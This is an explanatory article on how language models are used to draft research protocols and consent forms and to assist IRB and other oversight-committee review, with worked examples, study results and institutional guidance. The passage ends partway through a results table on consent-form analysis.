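# Language models in the preparation and review of research protocols for oversight committees

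## What do oversight committees decide, and where can a language model enter the process?

In the United States and many other countries, researchers may not begin certain experiments until a committee has approved a written plan of the work, called a protocol. This requirement covers much research on people, most research on animals, and laboratory work with engineered genetic material. The committee reads a submission, which consists of the protocol and the accompanying forms, consent documents and other papers. It can approve the study, ask for changes or reject it. Over the past few years, researchers have started using language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write submissions, and committees have started testing them as a way to check submissions.

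### The three committees

An institutional review board (IRB) protects the rights and welfare of people who take part in research. Most of its duties come from the Common Rule, a regulation shared by the US federal agencies that fund such research. The rule dates from 1991 and has had one large revision, in 2017, which is still in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). It requires a board to have at least five members of varied backgrounds, according to the Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). At least one member must have mainly scientific concerns, at least one must have mainly nonscientific concerns, and at least one must have no job or family tie to the institution. A member with a conflicting interest in a study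 may answer questions about it but may not take part in the review. The board may also invite outside experts, who do not vote.

An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) oversees work with engineered genetic material to protect laboratory staff, the surrounding community and the environment. It also needs at least five members, two of them local people unaffiliated with the institution (Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues, 2026, *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review*). The lead researcher first assesses the risk and proposes a level of containment. The committee must then satisfy itself that the procedures, project, personnel and facilities are adequate, according to *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research. A draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment*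 (2026) would extend the committee's remit to naturally occurring pathogens and to toxins. No single member may currently approve a project on the committee's behalf, but the draft would allow this for several lower-risk classes of experiment, according to NIH's comparison of the old and new rules (2026). Public comment closed on October 19, 2026.

An institutional animal care and use committee (IACUC) reviews research, testing and teaching that use animals. US Public Health Service policy requires at least five members, including a veterinarian, a scientist experienced in animal research, someone whose main concerns are outside science and someone from outside the institution. The protocol must justify the species and number of animals and explain how the researchers will control pain. It must also meet three principles, the 3Rs: replace animals with other methods where possible, reduce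 the number used, and refine procedures to cause less suffering. The workload can be heavy. Washington University in St. Louis's *Fiscal Year 2023 IACUC Office Metrics* lists 732 approved protocols from 474 lead researchers and a time to approval of 37 days.

Other countries have similar bodies under other names. A study on people goes to a research ethics committee in Britain and a research ethics board in Canada. Australia has animal ethics committees, and Britain has genetic modification safety committees.

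### What an IRB must find before it approves

An IRB does not vote on whether a study is a good idea in general. Section 46.111 of Title 45 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, which is part of the Common Rule, gives a list of findings. AAHRPP, the association that accredits human research protection programmes, reminds boards that they must find every item satisfied, and that the same goes for a single reviewer working alone. In plain words, the findings are these:

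- The risks are as low as a sound design allows. If participants are already having a suitable test as part of their care, the researchers use that one where they can.
- The risks that remain are reasonable, given the likely benefit to participants and the importance of what the study may teach.
- The choice of participants is fair.
- The researchers will seek informed consent from each participant or that person's legal representative.
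- They will document the consent, unless the rules let the board waive this.
- Where appropriate, the plan provides for monitoring the data to keep participants safe.
- Where appropriate, the plan protects privacy and keeps data confidential.
- If some participants are vulnerable to pressure, as children, prisoners and people with impaired decision-making may be, the study has extra safeguards for them.

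Checking a submission against this list involves three kinds of work, and the difference matters for any use of a language model. Some of it is clerical, such as checking for a missing form, which anyone with the papers and a checklist can do. Some is technical, such as finding the correct dose for a person of 75, which takes expert knowledge but has a right answer, at least in principle. The rest is value judgement. Two members can agree on every fact about a drug and still disagree about whether its benefit justifies its risk. The rule gives no formula for "reasonable", but it narrows the question by requiring the board to count the risks of the research itself and to leave out both the risks of treatment that participants would receive anyway and the possible long-range effects of applying the findings.

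A single criterion, such as informed consent, can require a clerical check, technical expertise and a broader judgement. A clerk can confirm that the consent form has a section on risks, and a pharmacologist can say whether the section is accurate. Whether it tells people what a reasonable person would want to know is a judgement about both people and drugs.

The number of members who review a study depends on the level of review. Exempt studies, such as many anonymous surveys, fall outside most of the rule, though some need a limited check of their privacy protections. Expedited review covers minor changes to approved studies, as well as research that carries no more than minimal risk and appears on a published list. The chair or one or more experienced members conduct it, and they can approve a study or require changes but cannot reject it. Everything else goes to the full board at a convened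 meeting. On a campus without much medical research, the full board reviews few studies. At the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, 67% of reviews were exempt, 23% were expedited and 3% went to the full board, according to *IRB Data for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

### Why institutions look for help

Review is expensive. Hosseini and colleagues cite AAHRPP's 2023 figures, which put an IRB's yearly budget at $294,916 to $2,517,398, depending on the number of studies and staff. These are probably typical budgets for small and large programmes rather than the extremes. An earlier edition, AAHRPP (2022), gives medians by size for academic institutions: $170,600 for those with up to 500 active studies and $2,422,615 for those with more than 4,000. One leading US centre told Hosseini and colleagues privately that it spent about $4.5 million in 2024. They found no comparable figures for IBCs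 and IACUCs, only anecdotal evidence that these cost about as much.

The staff are stretched as well. In the 2022 edition, the median institution had 181 active studies per staff member, and the largest institutions had 262. The median time from a complete submission was 14 days to the board's first review and 43.5 days to approval, so roughly a month passed after members first considered the study. These figures exclude the time taken to complete the submission. The University of Michigan (2024) counts from the first submission, including the office's check and the researchers' corrections, and its median for full-committee studies at one of its IRBs was 60.75 days in fiscal year 2024.

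In *Chat-IRB?*, an essay in favour of language models built for IRBs, Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues (2025) attribute the delay to several problems. Offices are short of money and staff. Submissions arrive with missing documents, contradictory details and consent forms full of jargon, and researchers are slow to answer the board's questions, which may themselves be unclear. Few boards have a searchable record of their past decisions. Many of these problems are clerical, which is why a tool that reads and writes text looks attractive, though software could only ease the effects of the money shortage, not end it.

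### What a language model is

A language model is a program trained on an enormous body of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It answers a question by producing one token, adding it to the text, and predicting again. Further training makes the answers follow instructions, and many recent models work through a problem in steps before they reply. But the basic procedure doesn't include looking up whether a statement is true. A model will probably give the right half-life for a drug if the figure appears in thousands of training documents, but if it appears in only two, the model may give a wrong number that is plausible in size, in the correct unit, and stated just as confidently. Such errors, usually called hallucinations, are hard to catch because the text lacks the hesitation or clumsy wording that readers often take as a sign that a writer is out of their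 depth. Systems that search for documents and draw on them make fewer of these errors, but they can still retrieve the wrong passage or summarise the right one badly.

### One study, from draft to approval letter

Suppose a geriatrician wants to test a new sleep drug in 200 people over 70 who have chronic insomnia. Half will take the drug and half a placebo for eight weeks. Earlier trials enrolled younger adults. The main worry is that some participants will fall because they are still drowsy in the morning or unsteady when they get up at night. A federal grant pays for the trial, so the Common Rule applies. The Food and Drug Administration's separate rules also apply because the trial tests a drug. The two sets of approval criteria are similar enough that the University of Pennsylvania's *Criteria for IRB Approval of Research* (2023) presents them to its board as one list.

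The specialist drafts the protocol, a consent form and a recruitment flyer, and fills in the board's application. Copying the same facts into each document is clerical work. Setting the dose and the number of participants and summarising earlier safety data are technical work. The specialist also makes value judgements before any committee sees the study, such as whether to enrol people with mild memory problems, who may benefit from the drug but may find it harder to give consent.

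A language model could help the applicant with nearly all of the writing, including turning notes into a protocol, simplifying the consent form and keeping the documents consistent. The danger is in the technical parts. If a generated summary of the safety data leaves out a report of falls, the specialist may not notice, and the board relies on the specialist for that information. Such an omission can lead to a death. Hosseini and colleagues recall the case of Ellen Roche, who died in a trial at Johns Hopkins University. Federal investigators attributed her death partly to an inadequate review of the literature on the study drug's risks, and both the researcher and the IRB took some of the blame. Reviews missed risks like this long before language models existed, and a model's omissions are another way it can happen.

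During pre-review, staff in the IRB office check that the packet is complete and consistent. They might find that the flyer is missing, or that the protocol says eight weeks where the consent form says six. This is the most clerical step, and the easiest place to imagine a review assistant, meaning a language-model system that helps the committee's side. It could list missing documents and mismatched details within minutes, and the specialist could run the same check before sending anything. If the protocol gives the dose as 5 milligrams and the consent form gives 10, a program can spot the mismatch, but someone who understands the trial has to determine which number is right.

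**Choosing the level of review.** Matching a study to the published list of expedited categories takes technical knowledge of the regulations, but deciding whether its risk is "minimal" is partly a value judgement. Boards usually compare the risk with that of ordinary life and routine examinations. Ordinary life at 75 already includes some risk of falling, so members could disagree about how much a sleep drug adds. In this case most would soon agree that the risk is more than minimal, and the study goes to the full board. Other cases are less clear, and boards are known to assign similar studies to different levels of review.

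A model could propose a level of review and quote the rule behind it. Proposing too low a level would be the more serious mistake, because fewer people would then read the protocol. Hosseini and colleagues suggest a safer order for expedited studies, in which a person first decides that the study qualifies and an AI tool then checks that everything needed to support the decision is present and correct.

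**Reviewers' comments.** Before the meeting, members read the submission and write down their concerns. A pharmacist raises the technical concern that older people may clear the drug more slowly, and asks for a lower starting dose and the exclusion of anyone taking another sedative. Another member notes that the consent form first mentions the risk of falling on page six. The Common Rule requires such forms to begin with the key information that would help a person decide whether to take part. Deciding whether the risk of falling belongs there requires judgement, though the decision is easy in this case.

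Here a review assistant could summarise the protocol, test it against each criterion, look up how the board handled earlier sleep studies and draft questions for the specialist, who might use another model to draft the answers. Proposals differ on when to run the assistant. Porsdam Mann and colleagues would have it do a preliminary analysis, so that members can save their attention for the harder cases. Hosseini and colleagues see more promise in running it after members have finished their own review, to look for anything they missed. Running it first saves members time, but they then read the protocol having already seen its findings. Running it afterwards saves little reading but gives a second check on the members' own work.

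**The meeting and the vote.** A majority of the members must be present, including at least one whose main concerns are nonscientific, and approval takes a majority of those present. By now the facts are mostly settled. Suppose the best estimate is that the drug will cause two additional falls among the hundred people who take it and help most of them sleep about half an hour longer. One member thinks that adults who have slept badly for years are entitled to take that chance. Another has seen what a broken hip does to a person of 80 and wants the trial to begin with people in their sixties. A larger study might sharpen the estimate of two falls, but the board would still have to judge how many falls half an hour of sleep is worth.

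A model could set out the arguments on each side, probably well. It could also draft the minutes, which must record attendance, vote counts, the reasons for any required changes and a summary of disputed points. Hosseini and colleagues report no evidence that any committee has let an AI system vote. Both they and Porsdam Mann and colleagues, who are much keener on the technology, want people to make the final decision.

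The board approves the trial on three conditions: a lower starting dose, a weekly balance test, and the risk of falls on the first page of the consent form. Drafting the approval letter from the minutes is clerical work that a language model could do, but a person should check the letter against the minutes, because the researchers may never learn of a condition it omits. The specialist revises the documents, perhaps again with a model's help, and the office confirms that the changes meet the board's conditions. Recruitment can then begin. Because the full board reviewed the trial, it will come back for review at least once a year while participants are taking the drug. The specialist would also need the board's approval before raising the dose.

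## How do researchers use language models to write their submissions?

Some researchers ask a language model to write a protocol or consent form from a short description of the study. Others write the documents themselves and ask a model to look for gaps. A general chatbot can do both jobs, and several universities and agencies have built tools for one or the other. The difference matters because the committee needs to learn from the submission what the researchers plan to do, and a model can produce a convincing plan that nobody on the team has thought through.

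### Tools that write the draft

The IRB Draft Generator is an early example, which Godwin, Bryant and colleagues (2024) presented in *IRB-draft-generator* as a way to ease an application process that inexperienced researchers can find difficult. According to Hosseini and colleagues, the user enters a brief description of the research, the hypothesis, the criteria for including and excluding participants, and the type of study design. The tool then searches PubMed, the main public index of biomedical papers, and produces a draft protocol.

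The geriatrician with the sleep drug might type half a page and get back a full document. Anything the half page left out, such as how staff will watch for falls, has to come from the papers the search retrieved or from patterns in the model's training data. The result may include a sensible plan for falls, but also a weekly clinic visit that the geriatrician has no staff to run. The developers suggest the tool can create substantial portions of an application, but Hosseini and colleagues point out that nobody has independently validated this.

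ConsentCrafter, a tool from the US National Cancer Institute, is used later, once a protocol exists. The study team uploads the protocol, and the tool uses it to fill in an NIH-approved consent template. Nelson, Topaloglu and Gulley (2026) report in *AI-Driven Transformation in Clinical Research* that a draft takes about three minutes and is written at an eighth-grade reading level. The draft includes official guidance in the margin and highlights where the team still has to make decisions. NIH's *Developing Documents Using the Research Optimizer* describes the result as only a starting draft and asks investigators to check with particular care what the form tells participants about procedures and risks.

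A model that drafts a consent form from a finished protocol has less to invent, because the protocol already gives the doses and visits. But if the protocol omits a risk, the consent form will probably omit it too. The two documents will then agree, so the IRB office won't see a mismatch that might have alerted it to the omission. The ConsentCrafter team also plans to help with the protocol itself. It has scheduled an adviser for use before IRB submission for the fourth quarter of 2026 and a "digital protocol composer" for the third quarter of 2027.

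### Tools that make the applicant think

Appalachian State University built a proofreading tool that leaves the writing to the applicant. More than 80% of the applications its IRB receives each year need edits, according to the university's *Introducing the App State IRB AI Proofreading Tool*. Since June 2025, applicants have been able to upload a draft and get comments within 15 to 30 seconds. The comments cover inconsistencies, recruitment, risk assessment and whether the study might qualify for exemption, among other things.

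EthicAlly (Grohmann, 2025) offers similar feedback in the social sciences and humanities. Grohmann explains that Austrian law regulates ethics review for biomedical research but not for social science, so some researchers there have no committee to apply to and little training. Grohmann, who heads the ethics committee of an Austrian research organisation, built the prototype partly for them. The user enters a field of research, a country and a proposal. The software adds a fixed set of instructions and sends everything to a general model (Claude Sonnet 4 in the version Grohmann describes), which returns a report in 30 to 60 seconds.

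The tool checks every proposal against essential principles such as informed consent and confidentiality. Where relevant, it also considers questions that come up in interviews and fieldwork, such as whether participants should be credited or remain anonymous. Its report suggests changes and gives an ethical risk score from 1 to 5. The score may work against the tool's purpose, because a researcher who gets a 1 could take it as a reason to stop reading.

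The University of Virginia and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US federal agency, are developing a chatbot for researchers preparing submissions. According to the university's *Large Language Models for IRB Protocol Generation*, it will help them work through the questions on the form and reason about research ethics. It will also generate protocol language, consent forms and recruitment text. The developers are fine-tuning models, which means training them further, on approved protocols that researchers donate. This should teach the chatbot what a successful application looks like, but probably less about what was wrong with the first draft, since approved versions already contain the corrections.

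A typical question on the form asks how the team will prevent patients from feeling pressured to take part. A drafting tool returns a paragraph about voluntary consent. A tool that questions the applicant could ask who will approach the patients. If the answer is "their own doctor", it could point out that some patients will find it hard to refuse, and the applicant might decide to send a research nurse instead.

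An applicant can switch from using a model for checking to using it for drafting with a single request. Northeastern University's *Leveraging AI for Easier IRB Submissions* (2025) suggests prompting the model to look for problems in the whole submission and then offer to draft responses to them.

A chatbot with "IRB" in its name is not necessarily reliable for preparing a submission. In 2024 Kwon and colleagues presented a conference poster with preliminary results from a review of 42 generative AI applications. According to Hosseini and colleagues, only four of the 42 had any IRB-specific training, and for one of those the training material was a single approved consent form. Only five could describe what an IRB does, which kinds of research it usually reviews and what informed consent normally requires. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that researchers who rely on such tools may not give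 the board enough accurate information for a proper review. These results apply more to the products available in 2024 than to current models, most of which could probably answer those questions. Even an application that describes the rules correctly could write a poor protocol.

### How good are machine-written consent forms?

Researchers have tested language models more closely on consent forms than on most other parts of a submission. In *Transforming Informed Consent Generation Using Large Language Models*, Shi, Luzuriaga and colleagues (2025) used Mistral 8x22B, an open model, to write the key information section that opens each consent form for four protocols from the IRB at UMass Chan Medical School. Eight evaluators, including physicians, clinical researchers and health informaticians, compared the results with the human-written versions. Two evaluators rated each protocol's pair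 of forms, so each average below comes from about eight ratings.

The score for accuracy and completeness was 3 for a complete section, 2 for an incomplete one, 1 for an absent one and 0 for an incorrect one. A separate checklist of 18 yes-or-no items measured readability, understandability and "actionability", meaning whether the reader learns what to do next. The P value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference, and researchers usually treat a value below .05 as significant.

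| Measure | Model | Human | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study purpose (0 to 3) | 2.88 | 2.63 | .16 |
| Duration and procedures (0 to 3) | 2.50 | 2.38 | .56 |
| Risks and discomforts (0 to 3) | 2.63 | 2.38 | .32 |
| Benefits (0 to 3) | 3.00 | 2.57 | .10 |
| Alternatives (0 to 3) | 2.75 | 2.75 | ≥.99 |
| Readability | 76.4% | 66.7% | .26 |
| Understandability | 90.6% | 67.2% | .015 |
| Actionability | 100% | 0% | <.001 |
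| School grade needed to read it | 7.95 | 8.38 | .77 |

The most striking result comes from a single checklist item, whether the section explains how a person gives consent, for example by signing a document. The model's text did this in 100% of cases, compared with 0% for the human text. This is an improvement, but adding one sentence to a template would achieve it too.

The understandability result has a different problem. Shi and colleagues graded the model's output with the same checklist they had used to write its instructions and refine that output. Nothing suggests that the people who wrote the original forms used it. The checklist also measures whether information is present, such as a statement that taking part is voluntary, rather than whether a patient understood it, and no patients took part in the study.

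The study found no significant difference in accuracy, but with a sample this small it could easily have missed one. The averages and their spread imply that raters marked the model's account of the risks as incomplete in three of eight ratings, compared with five of eight for the human version. So the model did at least as well as the people here, though both left things out. The four studies were also fairly easy tests, covering skin-to-skin care for newborns, bacteria in the mouth, COVID-19 tests and a digital health pilot for lung patients. None is much like a trial of a sedative in people over 70, where omitting a risk could put someone in hospital.

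Language models don't automatically use simpler wording either. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI*, a systematic review mostly about consent to treatment, covers 33 papers, 10 of which tested machine-written consent documents. In one of the 10, pamphlets from GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini required a tenth-grade reading level. In another, GPT-4 scored higher than the older GPT-3.5 on accuracy and three other measures, though neither model received the top rating for any response. The Mistral forms were simpler partly because Shi and colleagues wrote a separate instruction to bring the text below an eighth-grade reading level.

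Sometimes the organisation that runs the review board uses a language model to write part of a submission. WCG, a company that runs a commercial IRB, requires a key information summary in every new consent form, and some submissions arrive without one. WCG's *The Use of AI in Consent Form Development* describes using Microsoft's Copilot to write the missing summaries for clients who accept the use of AI. This saves a round of correspondence, but the board then has to review text that its own organisation produced. Someone on the research team should check the summary before the board approves it.

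### How many applicants use AI?

Nobody has a reliable count of how many researchers use language models to write their submissions. In *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools*, Challace Pahlevan-Ibrekic, director of regulatory affairs at the Feinstein Institutes for Medical Research, told Kusterbeck (2025) that institutions won't know how much AI shapes research design until they require disclosure.

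The nearest figure comes from the *2026 AI Survey* (2026) by the Association for Public Policy Analysis and Management, a society of policy researchers. More than 80% of its 322 respondents used general-purpose AI assistants, and nearly two-thirds used AI in their work at least weekly. The society recruited people through social media and its own emails, so those interested in AI may have been more likely to answer. The results also concern policy research in general, not ethics applications. Still, people who use a chatbot every week probably also use it for their IRB applications. In October 2025, a master's student at Johns Hopkins began a more relevant survey, *Perceptions of AI Tools in Preparing Research Study Materials* (2025), to collect the views of researchers and IRB professionals on using AI to prepare study documents.

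Some boards think they can recognise machine-written protocols. Thomas Harter, who chairs the IRB at Emplify Health-Gundersen, told Kusterbeck that some protocols had not followed the hospital's usual format, and members concluded that AI had written them. This is weak evidence. A new coordinator might make the same mistake, and a model given the hospital's template would probably get the format right. Harter's board has since added questions about AI to its application.

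### What universities tell applicants

Most universities that advise applicants on AI allow its use and tell them to check the results. Ohio University's *Guidance on Use of AI for the IRB Submission Process* sets no limit on its use beyond the university's information security standards, but gives examples of what goes wrong. Applicants must state on Ohio's form who will obtain consent, how, and where. The office has received AI-generated answers that explain why these details matter but never describe the study's own procedure. Applicants who use a model for one question at a time often list different procedures in different parts of the form. Machine-written consent forms often lack required elements or send participants with complaints to the wrong office.

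Ohio University warns that such errors lead to more comments and possibly extra rounds of revision, which can offset the time saved in writing. It gives no figures, and without them it is hard to tell whether language models add to the revisions, since most applications at a place like Appalachian State need edits anyway. The guidance also still refers to Google Bard, a name Google dropped in early 2024. Current models can read a whole submission at once, which should reduce the inconsistencies. But the applicant still has to supply details such as who will obtain consent in a particular clinic. Without them, a better model may replace the vague answer with a specific but wrong one, which the office will find harder to spot.

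San Diego State University's *Using AI in Human Subjects Research* repeats Ohio's warnings almost word for word. Both universities promise to judge every submission by the same criteria, but San Diego State adds that the use of AI may bring greater scrutiny. This is understandable, though it gives applicants a reason not to disclose that they used AI.

Northeastern University's IRB office uses AI every day and wants research teams to use it too. One of its prompts asks for a plain-language summary for the consent form, and tells the model not to add procedures and to flag any missing details. The office admits that its prompt for checking a whole submission is especially prone to hallucination. It also tells researchers not to leave risk assessment to AI, and to find an expert if they can't do it themselves.

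San Diego State's page also includes these prompts. Applicants first read that AI is unlikely to answer questions about specific research adequately, then further down find a prompt that asks a chatbot to review their specific study.

Two other institutions focus more on what researchers do before they use the tool, or what they must confirm afterwards. The University of Queensland's *Guide for responsible AI use in developing human research ethics applications* (2026) advises researchers to complete their own assessment of risk and consent first, and then use AI to improve the wording. Elsewhere, though, it recommends AI for brainstorming ethical issues and for suggesting privacy risks and ways to reduce them, so a researcher could follow either piece of advice and claim to have followed the guide.

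William Osler Health System, a Canadian hospital group, has the strictest rules of these institutions. Its *Guideline on the Use and Disclosure of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires applicants to disclose any use of generative AI in their study materials, including help with writing or literature reviews, and to name the tool, its version and its developer. Failure to disclose may count as research misconduct under the hospital's policy on responsible research. Applicants must also tick a box to confirm that they have reviewed the content and are fully knowledgeable about the protocol. The box makes the board's expectations clear, but someone who has only skimmed the protocol can still tick it.

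Other institutions ask for less. In *Draft and edit with AI*, Collins of Duke University suggests prompts for consent forms and recruitment letters and tells researchers to disclose AI help when the rules require it. The University of Michigan's *AI Use in Human Research Studies* covers AI that collects or analyses study data but expressly excludes AI used in protocol development. Many of these pages also warn applicants not to put confidential information into public chatbots.

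### Does the applicant still do the planning?

Hosseini and colleagues think disclosing the use of AI is enough for a journal article, because the authors remain responsible for its content, but not for an application to an oversight committee. They think an application should also reflect the team's own grasp of the moral issues in the study and its own plans for reducing the risks. A researcher who delegates the writing can get through the process knowing less about these things, even if they disclose that they used AI.

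This matters most after approval, when the researchers deal directly with participants. Suppose a 78-year-old in the sleep trial phones to report feeling unsteady at night but hasn't fallen. A geriatrician who worked out the plan for falls would probably recognise an early warning, but one who accepted a generated plan might record the call as a routine side effect.

In *Leveraging and exercising caution with ChatGPT and other generative artificial intelligence tools*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT a description of a procedure from an existing publication and had it write a training manual, an IRB application and a consent form. They presented this as useful help and reminded readers to check the results against institutional policy. An applicant who had barely thought about the procedure could produce the same documents in the same way.

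The IRB may not notice errors in a submission because, as Harter told Kusterbeck, investigators expect the IRB to catch their errors, while the IRB relies on investigators for sound science.

Hosseini and colleagues give no measurements of how much understanding researchers lose when they use a drafting tool, and they list the effect on researchers' understanding and behaviour among the questions policymakers should consider. An experiment to measure the loss wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could prepare applications with or without a drafting tool and, a month later, answer questions about what they would do if something went wrong.

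There are also good arguments for letting a model help. Much of the work in a submission is about language, and a researcher writing in a second language may plan a study carefully and still produce a confusing consent form. The University of Queensland recommends AI for turning jargon into plain language and for checking that a form explains the right to withdraw. Such a check may prompt an applicant to think about withdrawal for the first time. The researchers Grohmann has in mind may have no ethics training and no committee nearby, so without a model they may get no advice.

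Researchers reused template language long before chatbots, and Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that institutions often rely on checklists and ready-made toolkits. Some people therefore ask why AI should cause special worry if users of those tools don't fully understand the reasoning behind them either. Hosseini and colleagues reply that AI could make the problem worse by distancing researchers further from ethical reasoning.

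Their reply is persuasive for only some parts of a submission. A template supplies standard sentences and leaves blanks for the facts of the study. Nelson and colleagues note that NIH requires some consent language word for word, and retyping it doesn't make a researcher more ethical. To fill in the blanks, however, the applicant has to decide who will approach patients, which symptoms will stop the trial and whom to exclude. A template leaves those decisions to the applicant, but a model will fill in the blanks if asked. The case for researchers doing their own writing is therefore strongest in the sections on risk, recruitment and consent, and quite weak for the rest.

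### Would an AI search have helped Ellen Roche?

Ellen Roche died in 2001 (Hosseini and colleagues mistakenly write 1998) after inhaling hexamethonium in the Johns Hopkins study. The study's literature review had missed old reports linking the drug to lung damage. Bioethics Today's *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Clinical Research* also uses her death as a warning about AI searches, but a language model might equally have found the reports that people missed.

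Whether an AI system would find the one relevant paper depends on where it searches and how much it can read. A tool like the IRB Draft Generator searches PubMed, where many records from the middle of the twentieth century have no abstract. Hosseini and colleagues warn that AI systems may draw conclusions from abstracts alone because they can't access the full papers. Such a system might see only the title of an old report, and could easily miss it if the title didn't mention the lungs. A system with access to scanned papers and textbooks would have a much better chance of finding it. It could also work through several hundred results in minutes, including papers in languages that nobody on the team reads.

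A fair test of how well language models find drug risks would use drugs whose dangers appear in only a few obscure papers, and would compare what a model finds with what a medical librarian finds. Hexamethonium is no longer a good test case because Roche's death made its danger widely known, and a current model's training data probably includes many accounts of it.

Until someone runs that test, the order of the two searches matters a great deal. If the model goes first and reports no evidence of lung damage, a busy researcher may conclude that the drug doesn't harm the lungs, even though the search may have missed the evidence. A sample disclosure statement from William Osler Health System describes a better approach, in which the team reviews the literature in the standard way and then uses Open Evidence, an AI search tool, to look for anything it missed. The team also checks that every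 new reference is real. Used this way, the tool could have given the Johns Hopkins researchers a second chance to find the old reports, but someone would still have had to read them and decide whether to go ahead.

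## How would a review assistant for a committee be built?

In the essay *Chat-IRB?*, Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe how a board could build a review assistant in six steps and use it in four ways. They hadn't built one when they wrote the essay, and they call for pilot studies to test whether the idea works.

### The six steps

The board first collects its past submissions, questions to researchers, decision letters, minutes and policies, along with the relevant laws and the literature on research ethics. Someone then has to check all this for bias and confidential details, which will probably take longest at the many boards without a searchable archive. The quality of the records also varies. In Japan, according to *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, some reviewers organise their comments by study design, risks and benefits, while others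 write little more than "no issues". Training on such brief comments would teach a model the reviewers' verdicts but not their reasons.

The second step is to choose a model. Commercial models usually run on the supplier's computers, while an institution can run an open model on its own computers. Hosseini and colleagues add that if the applicant and the board use models from the same company, the board's model may be biased in favour of the applicant's text. A board can't control what applicants use, but it could test for this bias before it buys a model.

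Fine-tuning comes third. A program adjusts some of the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that its output moves closer to a set of examples. The first stage uses regulations and research ethics literature that would suit any IRB, so several institutions could share it. Each institution would then do the second stage itself, using its own policies and decisions.

The fourth step adds retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model before it answers. Fine-tuning mainly changes the model's general behavior, such as its vocabulary and the questions it generates, while retrieval gives it the exact text of a rule. When a policy changes, staff can replace the document, but a fine-tuned model may keep reproducing the old policy until someone retrains it. A board with little money should probably start with retrieval and pay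 for fine-tuning only if tests show that it helps.

In the fifth step, validation, the board runs the model on test tasks, compares its output with past human decisions, and asks staff, members and lawyers to assess it. The developers must leave the test cases out of training, or the model could score well by repeating decisions it was trained on.

In the last step, which begins after launch, the board regularly compares the model's first output with its own final decision and records the reasons for any differences. Developers then use these differences to train the model further, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

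### The four uses

In pre-review screening, the assistant checks that a submission is complete, flags possible ethical or legal problems, and proposes a level of review. For submissions that pass, it writes a preliminary report that summarises the study, lists relevant guidelines and past decisions, and tentatively assesses risks and benefits.

The third use is to check whether the board's proposed decision is consistent with its earlier ones. Suppose the board is about to let the geriatrician's sleep trial enrol people with mild memory problems, after refusing another team's similar request last year. The assistant would flag the difference, and the board would have to explain it or reconsider. The assistant could also check the protocol the funder approved against the one the board received.

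The fourth use is decision support. Members ask the assistant questions during deliberations, and it searches the board's records and the wider literature for answers with references.

Screening for missing documents is clerical work, but a tentative assessment of risks and benefits is a draft of the board's central value judgement. Joel Seah, who co-wrote the essay with Porsdam Mann and colleagues, accepts in an interview that such uses can influence the board's ethical judgement. Seah also asks whether a board with little expertise in ethics might be right to defer somewhat to a model that has proved accurate.

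### One question, step by step

Suppose the sleep trial takes blood from each participant to measure the drug, and the team wants to freeze what is left for future research. A board member asks the assistant whether the consent form states what happens to samples after a participant withdraws. The form and the other documents here are invented, but the search follows a method that Amugongo, Schaller and colleagues developed at the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim and described in *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse* (2026).

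The program first splits the consent form into passages. A separate model turns each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It has already done this for the board's policies and old decision letters. The question gets an embedding too, and the program compares it with each passage using cosine similarity:

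cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

Here q is the question's embedding and p is the passage's. The result is close to 1 when the question and passage are similar in meaning and close to 0 when they have little in common. This search can match a question about withdrawal to a passage headed "Leaving the study", even if the word "withdrawal" never appears in the passage. A second search looks for the question's words and gives rare words more weight. Amugongo and colleagues took the top five passages from each search, then combined the rankings with a weight of 0.7 for meaning and 0.3 for keywords.

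For the sleep trial, the most useful results might be these:

| Source | Passage |
|---|---|
| Consent form, page 11 | You may leave the study at any time. We will keep the information we have already collected. |
| Consent form, page 14 | We will freeze leftover blood for up to 15 years. You may write to the study office to have it destroyed. |
| Board policy on samples | Consent forms must explain whether participants can have samples destroyed, and any limits on this. |
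| Decision letter, earlier sleep study | Please add that you cannot recall samples already sent to other laboratories. |

The program passes these passages to the language model with the question and an instruction to answer only from the documents. A good answer would be "partly", because participants can have leftover blood destroyed by writing to the study office, but the form doesn't cover blood that has already gone to another laboratory. The answer should quote the passage from page 14 so the member can check it.

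Errors can arise at several points. If the search finds page 11 but misses page 14, the model may treat "information" as including blood and answer that the team will keep the blood. Amugongo and colleagues also had trouble with this distinction. They had to tell their system, which was meant to answer questions about data, to disregard passages that dealt only with samples. The program might also split page 14 in the middle of a sentence and lose an exception, or retrieve a policy that the board replaced last year.

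"The form does not state this" is harder to get right than "yes", because one passage can show that a form covers samples, but showing that it doesn't requires checking the whole form. The safest design therefore gives the model the entire consent form, which current models can easily take, and uses search only for the archive.

Even a correct answer from a search of the form alone may miss a conflict with the protocol. For example, the protocol might have the laboratory remove all codes from the frozen blood after a year. Nobody could then find a particular person's sample, so the team couldn't keep the form's promise to destroy it.

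### A test on 926 consent forms

Amugongo and colleagues built their system to find out what each consent form allows the company to do with trial data after the trial. It used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, to answer 21 questions about each form, such as whether outside researchers may use the data. The model had to give a supporting extract and its reasoning for every answer.

On the first 438 forms, 81.6% of the answers matched those of the company's experts. The team then tested the system on 488 new forms and revised the instructions three times along the way. Accuracy was 84.0% before the revisions and 92.1% on the final 104 forms. Over all 488 it was 89.6%, but it depended heavily on the question and on whether the form dealt with the subject at all:

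| Does the form allow or contain this? | Correct when the experts answered yes | Correct when the form was silent |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing with outside researchers | 270 of 314 | 147 of 149 |
| Sharing with sponsors, affiliates or data processors | 409 of 418 | 25 of 67 |
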